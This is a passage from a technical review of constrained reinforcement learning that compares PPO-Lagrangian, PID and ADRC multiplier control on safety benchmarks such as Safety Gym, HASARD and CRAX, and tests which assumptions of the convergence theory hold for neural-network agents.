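|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
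| Car Goal 1 | 33.4 | 13.3 | 25.5 | 10.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 | 30.7 |
| Car Goal 2 | 29.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 13.8 | 32.7 | 23.5 |
| Car Button 1 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 55.5 | 37.9 | 14.6 |
| Car Button 2 | 21.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 40.0 |
| Point Goal 1 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 8.4 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| Point Goal 2 | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Point Button 1 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
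| Point Button 2 | 25.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 48.9 | 28.9 |

CPO exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks. Its success on velocity and failure on navigation fit Achiam's explanation of why the 2017 and 2019 results disagreed. A speed limit is the same in every episode, like the fixed strip in the Circle task, whereas the navigation layouts change between episodes. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) ranks Lagrangian methods as the safest family and CPO-based methods second. It finds that CPO-based agents earn nearly as much reward as unconstrained ones but sacrifice safety to do so, particularly with complex robots.

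PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 32.6 on the navigation tasks looks worse than its near-compliance in 2019 mostly because the two results are on different scales. Safety Gym's violation score divides an agent's cost above the limit by unconstrained PPO's cost above the limit, and the latter is over 100 in six of these eight tasks. On that scale, PPO-Lagrangian averages 0.047 here, compared with 0.029 for the Point and Car robots in 2019. Its cost of 55.5 in Car Button 1 is more than twice the limit but gives a score of only 0.09.

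PPO-PID had a slightly lower average cost of 30.2 and a lower reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks. With the default gains, PID control had no clear advantage at the end of training. The choice of policy algorithm sometimes mattered more. On Car Goal 1, a PID-controlled agent with TRPO instead of PPO earned a reward of 25.5 at a cost of 28.9, while PPO-PID earned 10.6 at a cost of 30.7.

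OmniSafe also lists much smaller standard deviations for PPO-PID's costs than for PPO-Lagrangian's, for example 8 and 32 on Car Goal 1. The gap may reflect how the library averaged episodes before it computed the spread, rather than damping. PPO and TRPO both ignore cost and have almost the same average cost on this task, yet their standard deviations are 42 and 13.

### OmniSafe's case study on oscillation

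The documentation also has a case study of training behaviour, which plots the distribution of all episode costs over 10 million steps for four tasks with five seeds each. It measures oscillation by the highest costs and by how often the cost stays below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had larger extremes and exceeded the limit more often, while PPO-PID markedly reduced the extremes. CPO also fluctuated, but less than PPO-Lagrangian. The case study attributes PPO-Lagrangian's swings to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

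This is direct evidence for the 2020 paper's claim, but the plots leave out all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, even though the comparison is about the largest spikes. For an agent with an average cost of 30 and a standard deviation of 40, the plots would omit every episode above 150. For a steadier agent with the same average and a standard deviation of 10, the cut-off would be 60. The filter therefore hides the biggest spikes of the agent whose cost varies most.

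The plots also pool all episodes regardless of when they occurred, so one long overshoot at the start can produce the same distribution as many short swings throughout. These problems need different remedies, since a higher initial multiplier might prevent the early overshoot but would do little about the swings.

### Vision-based tasks in HASARD

In Safety-Gymnasium's standard tasks, the robot receives sensor readings as a short list of numbers. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested whether the same algorithms work when an agent sees only first-person images of 160 by 120 pixels. Their benchmark has six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, built on the engine of the video game *Doom*. In Remedy Rush, for instance, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for fall damage.

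Each agent trained for 500 million steps with five seeds. The published scores average the last ten data points of training. PPO-PID's costs cluster around 50 in three of the tasks and around 5 in the other three, which suggests that these are the limits. The table gives the reward, followed by the cost in brackets, for four of the tasks:

| Task | Level 1: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 1: PPO-PID | Level 2: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 2: PPO-PID | Level 3: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 3: PPO-PID |
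|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.5 (52.4) | 9.0 (49.8) | 4.5 (53.5) | 5.5 (50.3) | 2.0 (31.9) | 2.8 (33.9) |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.2 (45.0) | 231.5 (43.9) | 105.0 (52.4) | 162.2 (50.8) | 23.9 (35.0) | 54.0 (49.6) |
| Remedy Rush | 36.4 (5.25) | 38.2 (4.90) | 28.8 (5.72) | 32.9 (5.15) | 8.0 (9.74) | 13.5 (5.14) |
| Collateral Damage | 29.1 (5.61) | 43.3 (5.03) | 18.9 (5.61) | 27.2 (5.12) | 12.2 (5.29) | 14.5 (4.97) |

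PPO-PID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all twelve comparisons, usually at a lower cost. In the two remaining tasks, Volcanic Venture and Detonator's Dilemma, PPO-PID also had the lower cost at every level. Tomilin and colleagues call it arguably the most effective method on their benchmark and write that it consistently meets the constraints. Taken strictly, this is generous, since its average cost exceeds the limit (50 or 5) in about half of the 18 combinations of task and level, though never by more than 5%. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit in 15 of the 18, usually by 4% to 15%, and its cost is almost double the limit on the hardest level of Remedy Rush. The researchers attribute PPO-Lagrangian's misses to fluctuations caused by continually adjusting the multiplier.

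Overshoot still occurred during training with PID control, though. The researchers tracked where a PPO-PID agent went in Remedy Rush over 100 million steps. It first wandered at random and bumped into walls, then found a risky strategy with high rewards and high costs. It then became overly cautious and restricted its movements before settling on a strategy with high rewards and a cost within the limit. The final score doesn't show this overshoot and overcorrection.

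On the hardest levels, agents remained too cautious. The team trained one PPO-PID agent for 100 million steps on each level in turn and another for all 300 million steps on level 3. In Remedy Rush, training in stages raised the reward from 6.7 to 18.8 and the cost from 3.9 to 4.9, so the agent made better use of its cost limit. In Collateral Damage, it raised the reward from 11.5 to 15.3 at almost the same cost. Both results fit the explanation suggested for the 2019 walking robots, that they may have faced a strong penalty before they had learned the task.

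### CRAX: 24 combinations with ten seeds

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which can run thousands of copies of a task in parallel. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. This speed let them train each agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds. They averaged the final policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes, and the cost limit was 25 in every task.

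The eight tasks use different bodies. Besides the Point robot, there is a walker that has to place its feet between hazards (Pathway), a humanoid under a low ceiling (Height), a six-legged spider that has to keep some feet off the ground (Lift) and a robot arm (Reach). The table again gives rewards with costs in brackets:

| Task | Level 1: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 1: PPO-PID | Level 2: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 2: PPO-PID | Level 3: PPO-Lagrangian | Level 3: PPO-PID |
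|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 34.3 (24.9) | 34.0 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 25.6 (25.3) | 7.0 (18.8) | 8.6 (26.0) |
| Point Push | 26.6 (17.6) | 17.2 (19.9) | 10.9 (24.4) | 7.4 (25.2) | 5.8 (24.9) | 5.9 (24.5) |
| Point Circle | 89.9 (25.3) | 90.5 (21.8) | 64.5 (24.2) | 68.9 (26.5) | 53.5 (18.7) | 39.9 (21.6) |
| Reacher Reach | 100.2 (23.9) | 89.4 (23.4) | 66.6 (24.9) | 129.9 (26.1) | 18.5 (23.1) | 42.7 (23.6) |
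| Walker Pathway | 8,974 (16.6) | 4,633 (12.6) | 6,823 (20.0) | 4,186 (13.3) | 2,076 (14.8) | 1,148 (10.4) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,416 (14.3) | 1,594 (13.9) | 1,259 (9.0) | 844 (14.5) | 903 (4.2) |
| Humanoid Height | 2,793 (6.4) | 3,717 (7.6) | 1,703 (5.5) | 1,087 (5.4) | 1,984 (6.2) | 2,658 (6.0) |
| Spider Lift | 15.5 (9.6) | 15.4 (12.4) | 4.9 (8.8) | 10.2 (14.7) | 0.0 (1.4) | 0.0 (1.6) |

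PPO-Lagrangian ended within the cost limit of 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations (96%) and PPO-PID in 19 (79%). This is the opposite of the HASARD result, but it does not clearly show that the plain multiplier is better, because PPO-PID's five misses are between 0.2 and 1.5 above the limit. Noise alone puts an agent with an expected cost of exactly 25 above the limit about half the time, so counting passes favours agents that stay below it. On level 2 of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian passes with a cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7, while PPO-PID fails with a cost of 25.3 and a reward of 25.6.

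The reward results really do differ between suites. PPO-PID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in every HASARD comparison in the table and less in every Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. In CRAX, it earned more in 11 combinations and less in 12, with one tie. Together, these results don't support a general claim about which controller earns more.

Other algorithms' rankings differ even more between benchmarks. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. It had the highest reward among safe agents in 8 of CRAX's 24 combinations, more than any other method. In OmniSafe's navigation results, it exceeded the limit in all eight tasks and received almost no reward. The OmniSafe runs were a fiftieth as long, and the two teams wrote their own versions of the algorithm, so a method's name is a poor guide to how it will perform in someone else's code.

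### Overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues also measured what happened before the final evaluation. Their cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. For $K$ evenly spaced measurements, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)}{d},$$

which is the positive-part violation divided by $Kd$. The invented run that exceeded a limit of 25 by 75 for a fifth of its training, and passed Safety Gym's cost-rate test, has a cumulative violation of 0.2 × 75/25 = 0.6.

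The researchers computed and charted this measure for four algorithms on level 1. PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either agent exceeded the limit. This is the best independent support so far for the claim that PID control reduces overshoot. P3O, which had the most wins by final score, had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its excess, averaged over the whole run, was larger than the limit itself.

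Final scores don't show overshoot during training. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but ended safely within it. No agent ever exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway at level 1. Even unconstrained PPO ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0 on these tasks, so the limit didn't bind and a perfect safety score on them means very little.

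The amount of overshoot also depends on the code. To check their simulator, the researchers trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds and the same limit and speed threshold. Both agents reached a reward of about 3,000 with costs oscillating around 25, but the CRAX agent overshot less and reached its final reward after about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million. The two simulators handle physical contact differently and have different PPO implementations. If such details change the overshoot of one algorithm on one task, small differences between algorithms in separate papers can't be trusted.

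### Seeds and settings

Using ten seeds is unusual in this field. To see how much the number of seeds matters, Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 on every level 1 task and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score. It was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Some tasks need more seeds, since the half-width was still about 30% with ten on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

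Three seeds can also give similar results by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The 2019 Safety Gym paper also used three seeds, which would have been too few to distinguish PPO-Lagrangian from PPO-PID.

Settings unrelated to safety affected reward more than the multiplier did. When the researchers lowered PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 on Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, with its cost still at the limit, and PPO-PID's rose from 31 to 81. Changing the multiplier's learning rate by a factor of 10 on the same task left PPO-Lagrangian's reward between 24 and 39. With the lower clipping range, PPO-Lagrangian also earned more than the 64.5 that unconstrained PPO earned with the default range, so the default had lowered the reward of all the PPO-based agents.

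This also affects the published ranking. In the main results, FOCOPS, a trust-region method that doesn't use the clip, beat PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push by 64.3 to 26.6, but PPO-Lagrangian was ahead after the change. Shared default settings can favour one algorithm even though benchmark authors have none of their own to promote.

Final cost was much less sensitive. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one of the shared settings tested. The sweeps recorded only final scores, so they don't show whether overshoot is equally robust.

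The 2020 experiments compared the two controllers at the same integral gain, but CRAX uses a learning rate of 3 for the plain multiplier and an integral gain of 0.01 for the PID version. According to the spring equation, a lower integral gain makes swings larger, so this difference should have put PPO-PID at a disadvantage. Its lower cumulative violation is therefore probably due to the proportional term, whose gain was 10.

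### Fixed and learned multipliers

If the designer knew the right multiplier in advance, it could be fixed and would not oscillate. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot. They trained agents with many fixed multipliers, ten seeds for each, and plotted final reward and cost against the multiplier. The best fixed value is where the cost curve crosses the limit of 25.

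The best fixed multiplier varied from task to task with no pattern a designer could use to guess it, and reward fell quickly when the multiplier was set higher. A learned multiplier matched the best fixed one on Circle and Goal and outperformed it on Button and Push.

This is surprising because, under strong duality, no policy beats the constrained optimum at the optimal multiplier. The explanation must lie in how the agents learn, and Spoor and colleagues point to very different training paths. A fixed multiplier applies its full penalty from the first step, when the agent hits hazards often and collects little reward. A learned multiplier changes as the agent improves, which may leave more room to discover the task.

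A revised version from March 2026 extended the study to eight tasks, two cost limits and 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time. The best fixed multiplier was a poor way to hit a cost limit. On the Circle task, its cost was 4.75 against a limit of 25. On the four velocity tasks, its costs were between 0.5 and 6.3, while the learned multipliers' costs were between 17 and 30.

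This is partly because the curves used to pick the fixed value were smoothed, and partly because small changes in the multiplier have large effects. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Ant Velocity, the fixed multiplier averaged a reward of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both learned versions averaged over 3,300.

The learned multipliers weren't reliable either. Neither the usual update nor the PID version stayed within the limit on all four velocity tasks, and which one did better depended on the task and even on the limit within a task. The researchers therefore recommend testing every method at several limits. They also note that a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs violate it, and ask whether designers should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

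The 2025 version reports that the usual multiplier oscillates and that PID control can reduce the oscillation. But it also finds that PID control, which it says "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", is sensitive to its gains and doesn't consistently beat the usual update.

The revised experiments are a weak test of PID control because they use a single setting, with the proportional and integral gains both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With equal gains, a given excess adds only as much through the proportional term as through one update of the integral term, which is very little compared with what the integral term accumulates over hundreds of updates. In their test of reward scales, Stooke and colleagues had used a proportional gain 100 times the integral one. The integral gain in the revised experiments is also 350 times smaller than the usual multiplier's learning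 rate of 0.035. The "PID" agent was therefore close to a plain multiplier with a much smaller step size. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that other gains might have given different results.

### Cancelling the drift in cost

A PID controller reacts to the cost and its recent changes. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another established method from control engineering, is designed to estimate how the cost would change without a penalty and to cancel that change in advance. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ADRC to adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

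Platt and Barr's equations show why this could work. They imply that the excess over the limit, $g$, changes at the rate

$$\dot g = w - b\lambda, \qquad w = \nabla g^\top \nabla J_r, \qquad b = \|\nabla g\|^2.$$

The drift $w$ is how fast the cost would rise if the agent pursued reward alone. If $w$ and $b$ were known, the controller could set $\lambda = (w + kg)/b$ for some positive $k$. The excess would then follow $\dot g = -kg$ and shrink to zero without oscillating.

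In practice, the drift is unknown and changes as the agent learns. The textbook version of ADRC therefore runs a small model alongside the system, called an extended state observer. It keeps an estimate $z_1$ of the excess and an estimate $z_2$ of the drift, and corrects both by the prediction error $e = g - z_1$:

$$\dot z_1 = z_2 - b\lambda + \beta_1 e, \qquad \dot z_2 = \beta_2 e, \qquad \lambda = \max\Bigl(0,\; \frac{z_2 + k z_1}{b}\Bigr).$$

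If the cost rises faster than the model predicted, the observer raises its estimate of the drift, and the multiplier rises with it.

Suppose an ant has just learned to run, and without a penalty its cost would rise by 6 per update. Each unit of the multiplier lowers the cost by 20 per update, and $k$ is 0.2. Once the observer has found this drift of 6, the multiplier is 6/20 = 0.3 when the cost is at the limit, which holds the cost there. If the cost is 10 over the limit, the multiplier is (6 + 0.2 × 10)/20 = 0.4. A plain multiplier that started at zero would still be zero when the cost first reached the limit, and would rise only while the cost was over it.

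The estimate also has drawbacks. The controller needs a reasonable value for $b$, which changes during training along with the gradients. A fast observer registers noise in a batch of episodes as drift, but slowing it down brings back the delay it was supposed to remove.

Zhang and colleagues present the usual multiplier and the PID version as special cases of their framework. They attribute the failures of both methods to sensitivity to their settings and to the lag between cost and multiplier. Their experiments show reductions of up to 74% in safety violations, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost.

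These figures are best cases, as "up to" indicates, so a designer can't use them to predict results on a new task. Of the three, the size of violations is the most relevant to overshoot. A lower average cost may just mean that the agent stayed further below the limit than necessary. The gains also depend on how well the competing controllers were tuned, which is a general problem when the same paper introduces a method and runs the competing ones.

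### Measuring training separately from its result

These studies differ in when they measure cost and in how they publish it:

| Study | Cost at the end of training | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | Table for 14 tasks | Distributions for 4 tasks, as plots |
| *HASARD* | Table, average of the last 10 data points | Learning curves |
| *CRAX* | Table, average of 128 episodes | Learning curves, and cumulative violation for 4 algorithms on level 1 as a chart |
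| Spoor and colleagues | Table, average of the last 5% of training | Learning curves |
| *Saute RL* | Evaluation of saved policies | Table with mean and upper quantiles |

Only *CRAX* measures positive-part violation, and it does so for only half the algorithms on a third of the combinations. In *Saute RL*, PID control lowered the average training cost on Car Goal but not the cost of the worst episodes, and CPO shows the same pattern. CPO's average cost was 16.8, compared with 19.9 for an agent without a constraint, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs above 73, compared with 68 for the unconstrained agent.

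Even final scores are measured in different ways. An average over the last 5% of training covers many slightly different policies, so a cost that swings between 10 and 40 can average exactly 25. Evaluating only the last policy would instead give the cost at whatever point in the swing training stopped. The paper on CRAX is unclear about which kind of score it reports. Its main text describes evaluation episodes of the final policy, while its appendix describes the reported costs as sums from training episodes.

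Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should be the main concern. They argue that Lagrangian methods aim to meet the limit eventually rather than enforce it strictly throughout training, so a designer could deploy the best policy that appeared during training. That is reasonable in a simulator but doesn't help a robot that learns in a real building.

Picking the best policy also introduces a bias. If 100 saved policies all have an expected cost of 28, and each estimate has a standard error of 4.6, as in the two-route robot's batches, about 26 will appear to be within a limit of 25 by chance. The designer would have to retest the chosen policy on new episodes before relying on its score.

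All of these measures add up costs regardless of how they are spread over an episode. One robot may spend 25 steps in a row inside a single hazard, while another touches 25 hazards for one step each. Both have a cost of 25, so every measure in the table gives them the same violation. The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps would distinguish them, since it is 25 for the first robot and 1 for the second. This may be the more useful measure when harm builds up with exposure, as in an overheating motor.

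## Which assumptions of the theory hold for the neural-network agents

The tabular bounds rely on seven assumptions, including a finite table of states and small, prescribed steps. Theorems about neural agents drop some of these and add others, such as a multiplier that changes much more slowly than the policy. The table below shows whether each assumption holds for PPO-Lagrangian and its PID-controlled variant on Safety Gym and its successors. Few experiments have tested an assumption directly, so most verdicts are based on how the algorithms work and on their agents' final costs.

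| Assumption | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong duality | Holds approximately | The theorem is exact only for unrestricted policies, but many agents settle close to the limit |
| A separate table entry for each state | Fails | One network covers all states, so an update for one state changes others |
| A strictly safe policy exists | Holds | A robot that stands still away from fixed obstacles incurs no cost |
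| Training can find a safe policy | Fails in some tasks | On two of eight navigation tasks, three algorithms all ended at a cost of 40 or more, with a limit of 25 |
| A known cap on the multiplier | Holds approximately | A trial run without the constraint gives a rough value |
| Optimistic exploration | Fails | PPO has no bonus for untried actions |
| Accurate evaluation | Fails | The average of 30 episodes can easily be off by 9 |
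| Updates and limit count cost in the same way | Unknown | Updates discount future costs and the limit doesn't, but the benchmarks don't isolate the effect |
| A slow multiplier | Fails | Default multiplier step sizes are over 100 times the policy's |
| A fixed environment | Holds | Standard benchmarks draw every layout from the same distribution |
| A long enough run | Fails | A run has 10,000 episodes, and the regret bound needs more than a million |

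### Duality with a limited network

The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues is one of the few results that doesn't need a table. It covers continuous states and actions, as long as the policy can be any distribution over actions in each state. A network can't represent every such policy, and their second theorem bounds what this costs. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step,

$$D_\theta \;\ge\; J^* - (1+\lambda_\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

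where $J^*$ is the best reward within the limit and $D_\theta$ is the solution of the dual problem for network policies. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, in any state, between a policy and the network's best imitation of it. It adds up the absolute differences in action probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

The bound can be uninformative because it depends on $\lambda_\epsilon$, the optimal multiplier for a stricter problem whose cost limit is lower by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Safety Gym's limit allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps, which corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The stricter limit therefore reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.025$. Above that value, no policy can satisfy the limit, so $\lambda_\epsilon$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A Gaussian policy that approximates an even choice between two separate steering directions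 has an error $\epsilon$ of about 1, far above 0.025.

The actual gap may still be small. The theorem requires the network to imitate every policy, but only policies close to the best one matter. Safety Gym's random layouts probably help too. Even with a deterministic policy, a robot can adjust its average cost gradually by driving through hazards only in layouts where the detour is long. In CRAX, several agents ended with costs within 1 of the limit of 25, which would be unlikely if the available policies jumped from far below the limit to far above it. However, a cost near the limit doesn't show how much reward the agent gave up.

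Paternain and colleagues also bound the number of multiplier updates. If the multiplier starts at zero and the agent finds a policy within $\delta$ of the best one for each multiplier value, then after at most

$$\frac{(\lambda^*)^2}{2\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

updates the dual value is no more than $\eta B/2 + \delta + \varepsilon$ above $J^*$. Here $B$ is the square of the largest possible distance from the limit. In the discounted version of Safety Gym, that distance is 97.5. A multiplier step size of 0.004 then leaves an error of up to 19 on a scale where the total reward is at most 100. A step size of 0.0001 cuts this to 0.5, but getting within $\varepsilon = 1$ may take 5,000 updates if the correct multiplier is 1. PPO-Lagrangian makes about 333 updates in a run of 10 million steps, and it improves the policy only slightly before each one.

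Even a perfect dual value doesn't determine the final policy, as the two-route robot's tie at the correct multiplier shows.

### A safe policy exists, but training may miss it

Hazards, vases and pillars don't move by themselves, so a robot that starts clear of them and stands still incurs no cost. In tasks with only these obstacles, the Slater gap equals the full cost limit of 25. Gremlins move, and Ray and colleagues point out that a robot has to stay out of their path. But some agents still ended well below the limit on Button tasks, which suggests that strictly safe policies exist there too.

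This gives the designer a rough cap for the multiplier. On Point Goal 1, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of about 25, while a robot that stands still earns about 0. The optimal multiplier is therefore at most about 25/25 = 1, and a cap of 2 would satisfy the tabular proof. The estimate could be too low because PPO may not have found the highest possible reward.

The existence of a safe policy doesn't guarantee that a method using gradient steps will find one. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove that a multiplier method with a neural policy converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that every local minimum of the expected cost is within the limit. Under this assumption, an agent that ignored reward and only reduced its cost would never get stuck above the limit.

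This can fail even if a perfectly safe policy exists. Suppose a robot crosses a band of hazards at its narrowest point. Any small change of course makes the crossing longer and raises the cost, although turning back would avoid the hazards.

OmniSafe's results show that training can miss a safe policy, but they don't show why. On Point Goal 2, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 41.2. An agent that stood still would have earned nearly as much reward with zero cost. The trained agent may have been stuck in a local minimum, or its training may have been too short or too noisy.

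The walking robots of 2019, by contrast, nearly met the limit but earned almost no reward. The theorem of Tessler and colleagues allows this because it guarantees only a policy within the limit, which may still earn little reward. They note that guaranteeing the best policy would need stricter assumptions, such as convexity, which don't hold in practice.

### Exploration without a bonus

The tabular algorithm favors untried actions by adding a bonus that depends on visit counts. PPO tries new actions only because its policy is random. Visit counts have no direct equivalent for a robot whose sensors almost never give the same readings twice.

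Suppose the two-route robot has learned to drive through the hazard with probability 0.999 before the multiplier starts to rise. Then only about 3% of its 30-episode batches include a detour. In the other batches, every episode has the same reward and cost, so if the critics are accurate, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change, however high the multiplier is.

Meanwhile, the multiplier rises by 0.004 × 25 = 0.1 per batch. The first detour comes after 34 batches on average, when the multiplier is about 3.4, more than 40 times its correct value of 0.08. By then the robot has spent about 1,000 episodes over the limit, and the penalty will push it far too strongly toward avoiding cost. An optimistic agent would have tried the detour early. The cost curve would look just the same if the multiplier were badly tuned instead.

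Real agents rarely choose actions with so little randomness. Ray and colleagues designed the four-legged Doggo so that even random motor commands should keep it upright and moving. The missing bonus probably matters less for simple movements than for safe behaviour that requires many correct steps in a row. It is also unclear whether a bonus would help, since the bonuses in the tabular proof are too large to be useful in a run of this length.

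### What thirty episodes reveal about cost

A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50, an illustrative value, the standard error of the batch average is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 9.$$

This standard error is more than a third of the limit of 25. An agent with an expected cost of 20 meets the limit but would appear to exceed it in about 29% of its batches. To reduce the standard error to 1, the agent would need 2,500 episodes per batch, a quarter of the whole run.

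The tabular agent also has noisy data, but it evaluates each new policy using all the data it has collected, so its errors shrink as it collects more. PPO-Lagrangian discards each batch, so its estimate is no better at the end of training than at the start. With a standard deviation of 50 per episode, the average of 10,000 episodes would have a standard error of 0.5.

Stooke and colleagues used only about 13 episodes per update, which gives a standard error of nearly 14. Their smoothing reduces this to about 2 but mixes in costs from earlier policies.

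Errors in the cost critic are harder to remove because they don't average out over many batches. The multiplier can correct some of them. If the critic predicts half the true cost everywhere, the agent takes too many risks, the measured cost stays high and the multiplier rises to twice the value it would need with an accurate critic. This works because the multiplier is updated from measured costs rather than the critic's predictions, a choice Tessler and colleagues also make for this reason. But if the critic underestimates the danger of gremlins and overestimates that of hazards, no single multiplier corrects both errors.

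### Harm beyond the discount horizon

The limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode, but policy updates usually discount later costs. Raising the Lagrange multiplier can't always correct for this. Suppose a robot must commit to one of two routes at the start of an episode, and each step in a hazard has a cost of 1. The first route goes through a hazard for 10 steps. The second is safe for 300 steps and then crosses a hazard for 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second route has the lower discounted cost, so raising the multiplier pushes the policy toward it even though its total cost is five times higher.

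| Route | Total cost | Discounted cost at the start, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at once, for 10 steps | 10 | 9.6 |
| Hazard after 300 steps, for 50 steps | 50 | 1.9 |

If both routes bring the same reward, the robot chooses the second one, which exceeds the limit of 25, so the multiplier rises. A higher multiplier gives the discounted cost more weight, so the robot prefers the second route more strongly and the multiplier keeps rising.

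Tessler and colleagues exclude this case by assuming, in their second theorem, that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit. Their example is a robot with a limit on its average motor torque. A policy that applies no torque minimises both the original and the discounted cost, so the discounted cost can safely replace the original in training if training can reach that policy from any starting point.

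In Safety Gym, a robot can often steer away shortly before a contact, so the mismatch is probably mild. It could be serious in tasks where an early decision commits the agent to harm much later.

### How slowly the multiplier has to move

Let $\eta_k$ be the multiplier's step size at update $k$ and $\beta_k$ the policy's. The convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues requires

$$\sum_k \eta_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \bigl(\eta_k^2 + \beta_k^2\bigr) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\beta_k} \to 0.$$

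The first condition ensures that the step sizes don't limit how far either variable can move. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for noise to average out. The third makes the multiplier change much more slowly than the policy, so the multiplier is nearly constant while the policy learns, and the policy has nearly settled each time the multiplier changes. The critic has to learn faster than the policy.

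For example, $\eta_k = 1/k$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.6}$ satisfy all three. After 333 updates, the multiplier's step size is about a tenth of the policy's. But if the excess cost is constant, nearly half of the multiplier's movement over those updates happens in the first ten. The ant in CPO's Circle task learned to run only after about 350 updates. By then, the same excess cost would move this multiplier only 1/350 as far as it would have at the first update.

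PPO-Lagrangian normally keeps its step sizes constant, so it violates the second and third conditions. With constant step sizes, the ratio between them cannot tend to zero. The ratios of 117 to 167 that Baelde found in public code somewhat overstate the difference in speed, because PPO takes several gradient steps for each multiplier step.

A slow multiplier is also unsafe during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. They add that even a multiplier that starts at the correct value may have to move away from it, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

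Using separate critics for reward and cost removes one practical reason to update the multiplier slowly. Tessler and colleagues use a single critic for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, so its predictions become outdated whenever $\lambda$ changes. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics, so they can combine the predictions with any new multiplier immediately. This makes fast multipliers workable, but the proof still doesn't cover them.

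Tessler and colleagues tested the method in runs of finite length, training six simulated robots with PPO and requiring the average torque to stay below 25%. Three ended within the limit and three slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. On the humanoid, none of four fixed penalties brought the torque below 28%, while the adaptive penalty brought it to 24.3%. On the two-legged walker, however, a fixed penalty of 0.1 earned more reward than the adaptive one (824 compared with 592) and used much less torque.

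The tabular bounds don't require separate timescales. OptPrimalDual-CMDP updates the policy and the multiplier with step sizes that both scale as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so their ratio doesn't depend on the length of the run. Its guarantee covers only averages over the whole run.

### Why a faster multiplier helped in one experiment and not in another

In the PID experiments, Stooke and colleagues found that a higher multiplier rate made the swings in cost smaller and shorter. In the tabular simulation, Müller and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. The results most likely differ because Stooke and colleagues raised only the multiplier's rate, whereas the equations of Müller and colleagues use one rate for both variables.

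The two-route robot shows why this matters. Give its policy the step size $\beta$ and its multiplier the step size $\eta$, and start at $p = 1/2$ with a multiplier of zero. For small steps, the cost swings around the limit with

$$\text{size} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\eta}}, \qquad \text{period} \approx \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{\beta\eta}}.$$

The size depends on the ratio of the step sizes and the period on their product.

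| Policy step size | Multiplier step size | Distance of cost from the limit | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | up to about 2 | 500 episodes |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | up to about 2 | 250 episodes |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | up to about 0.7 | 160 episodes |
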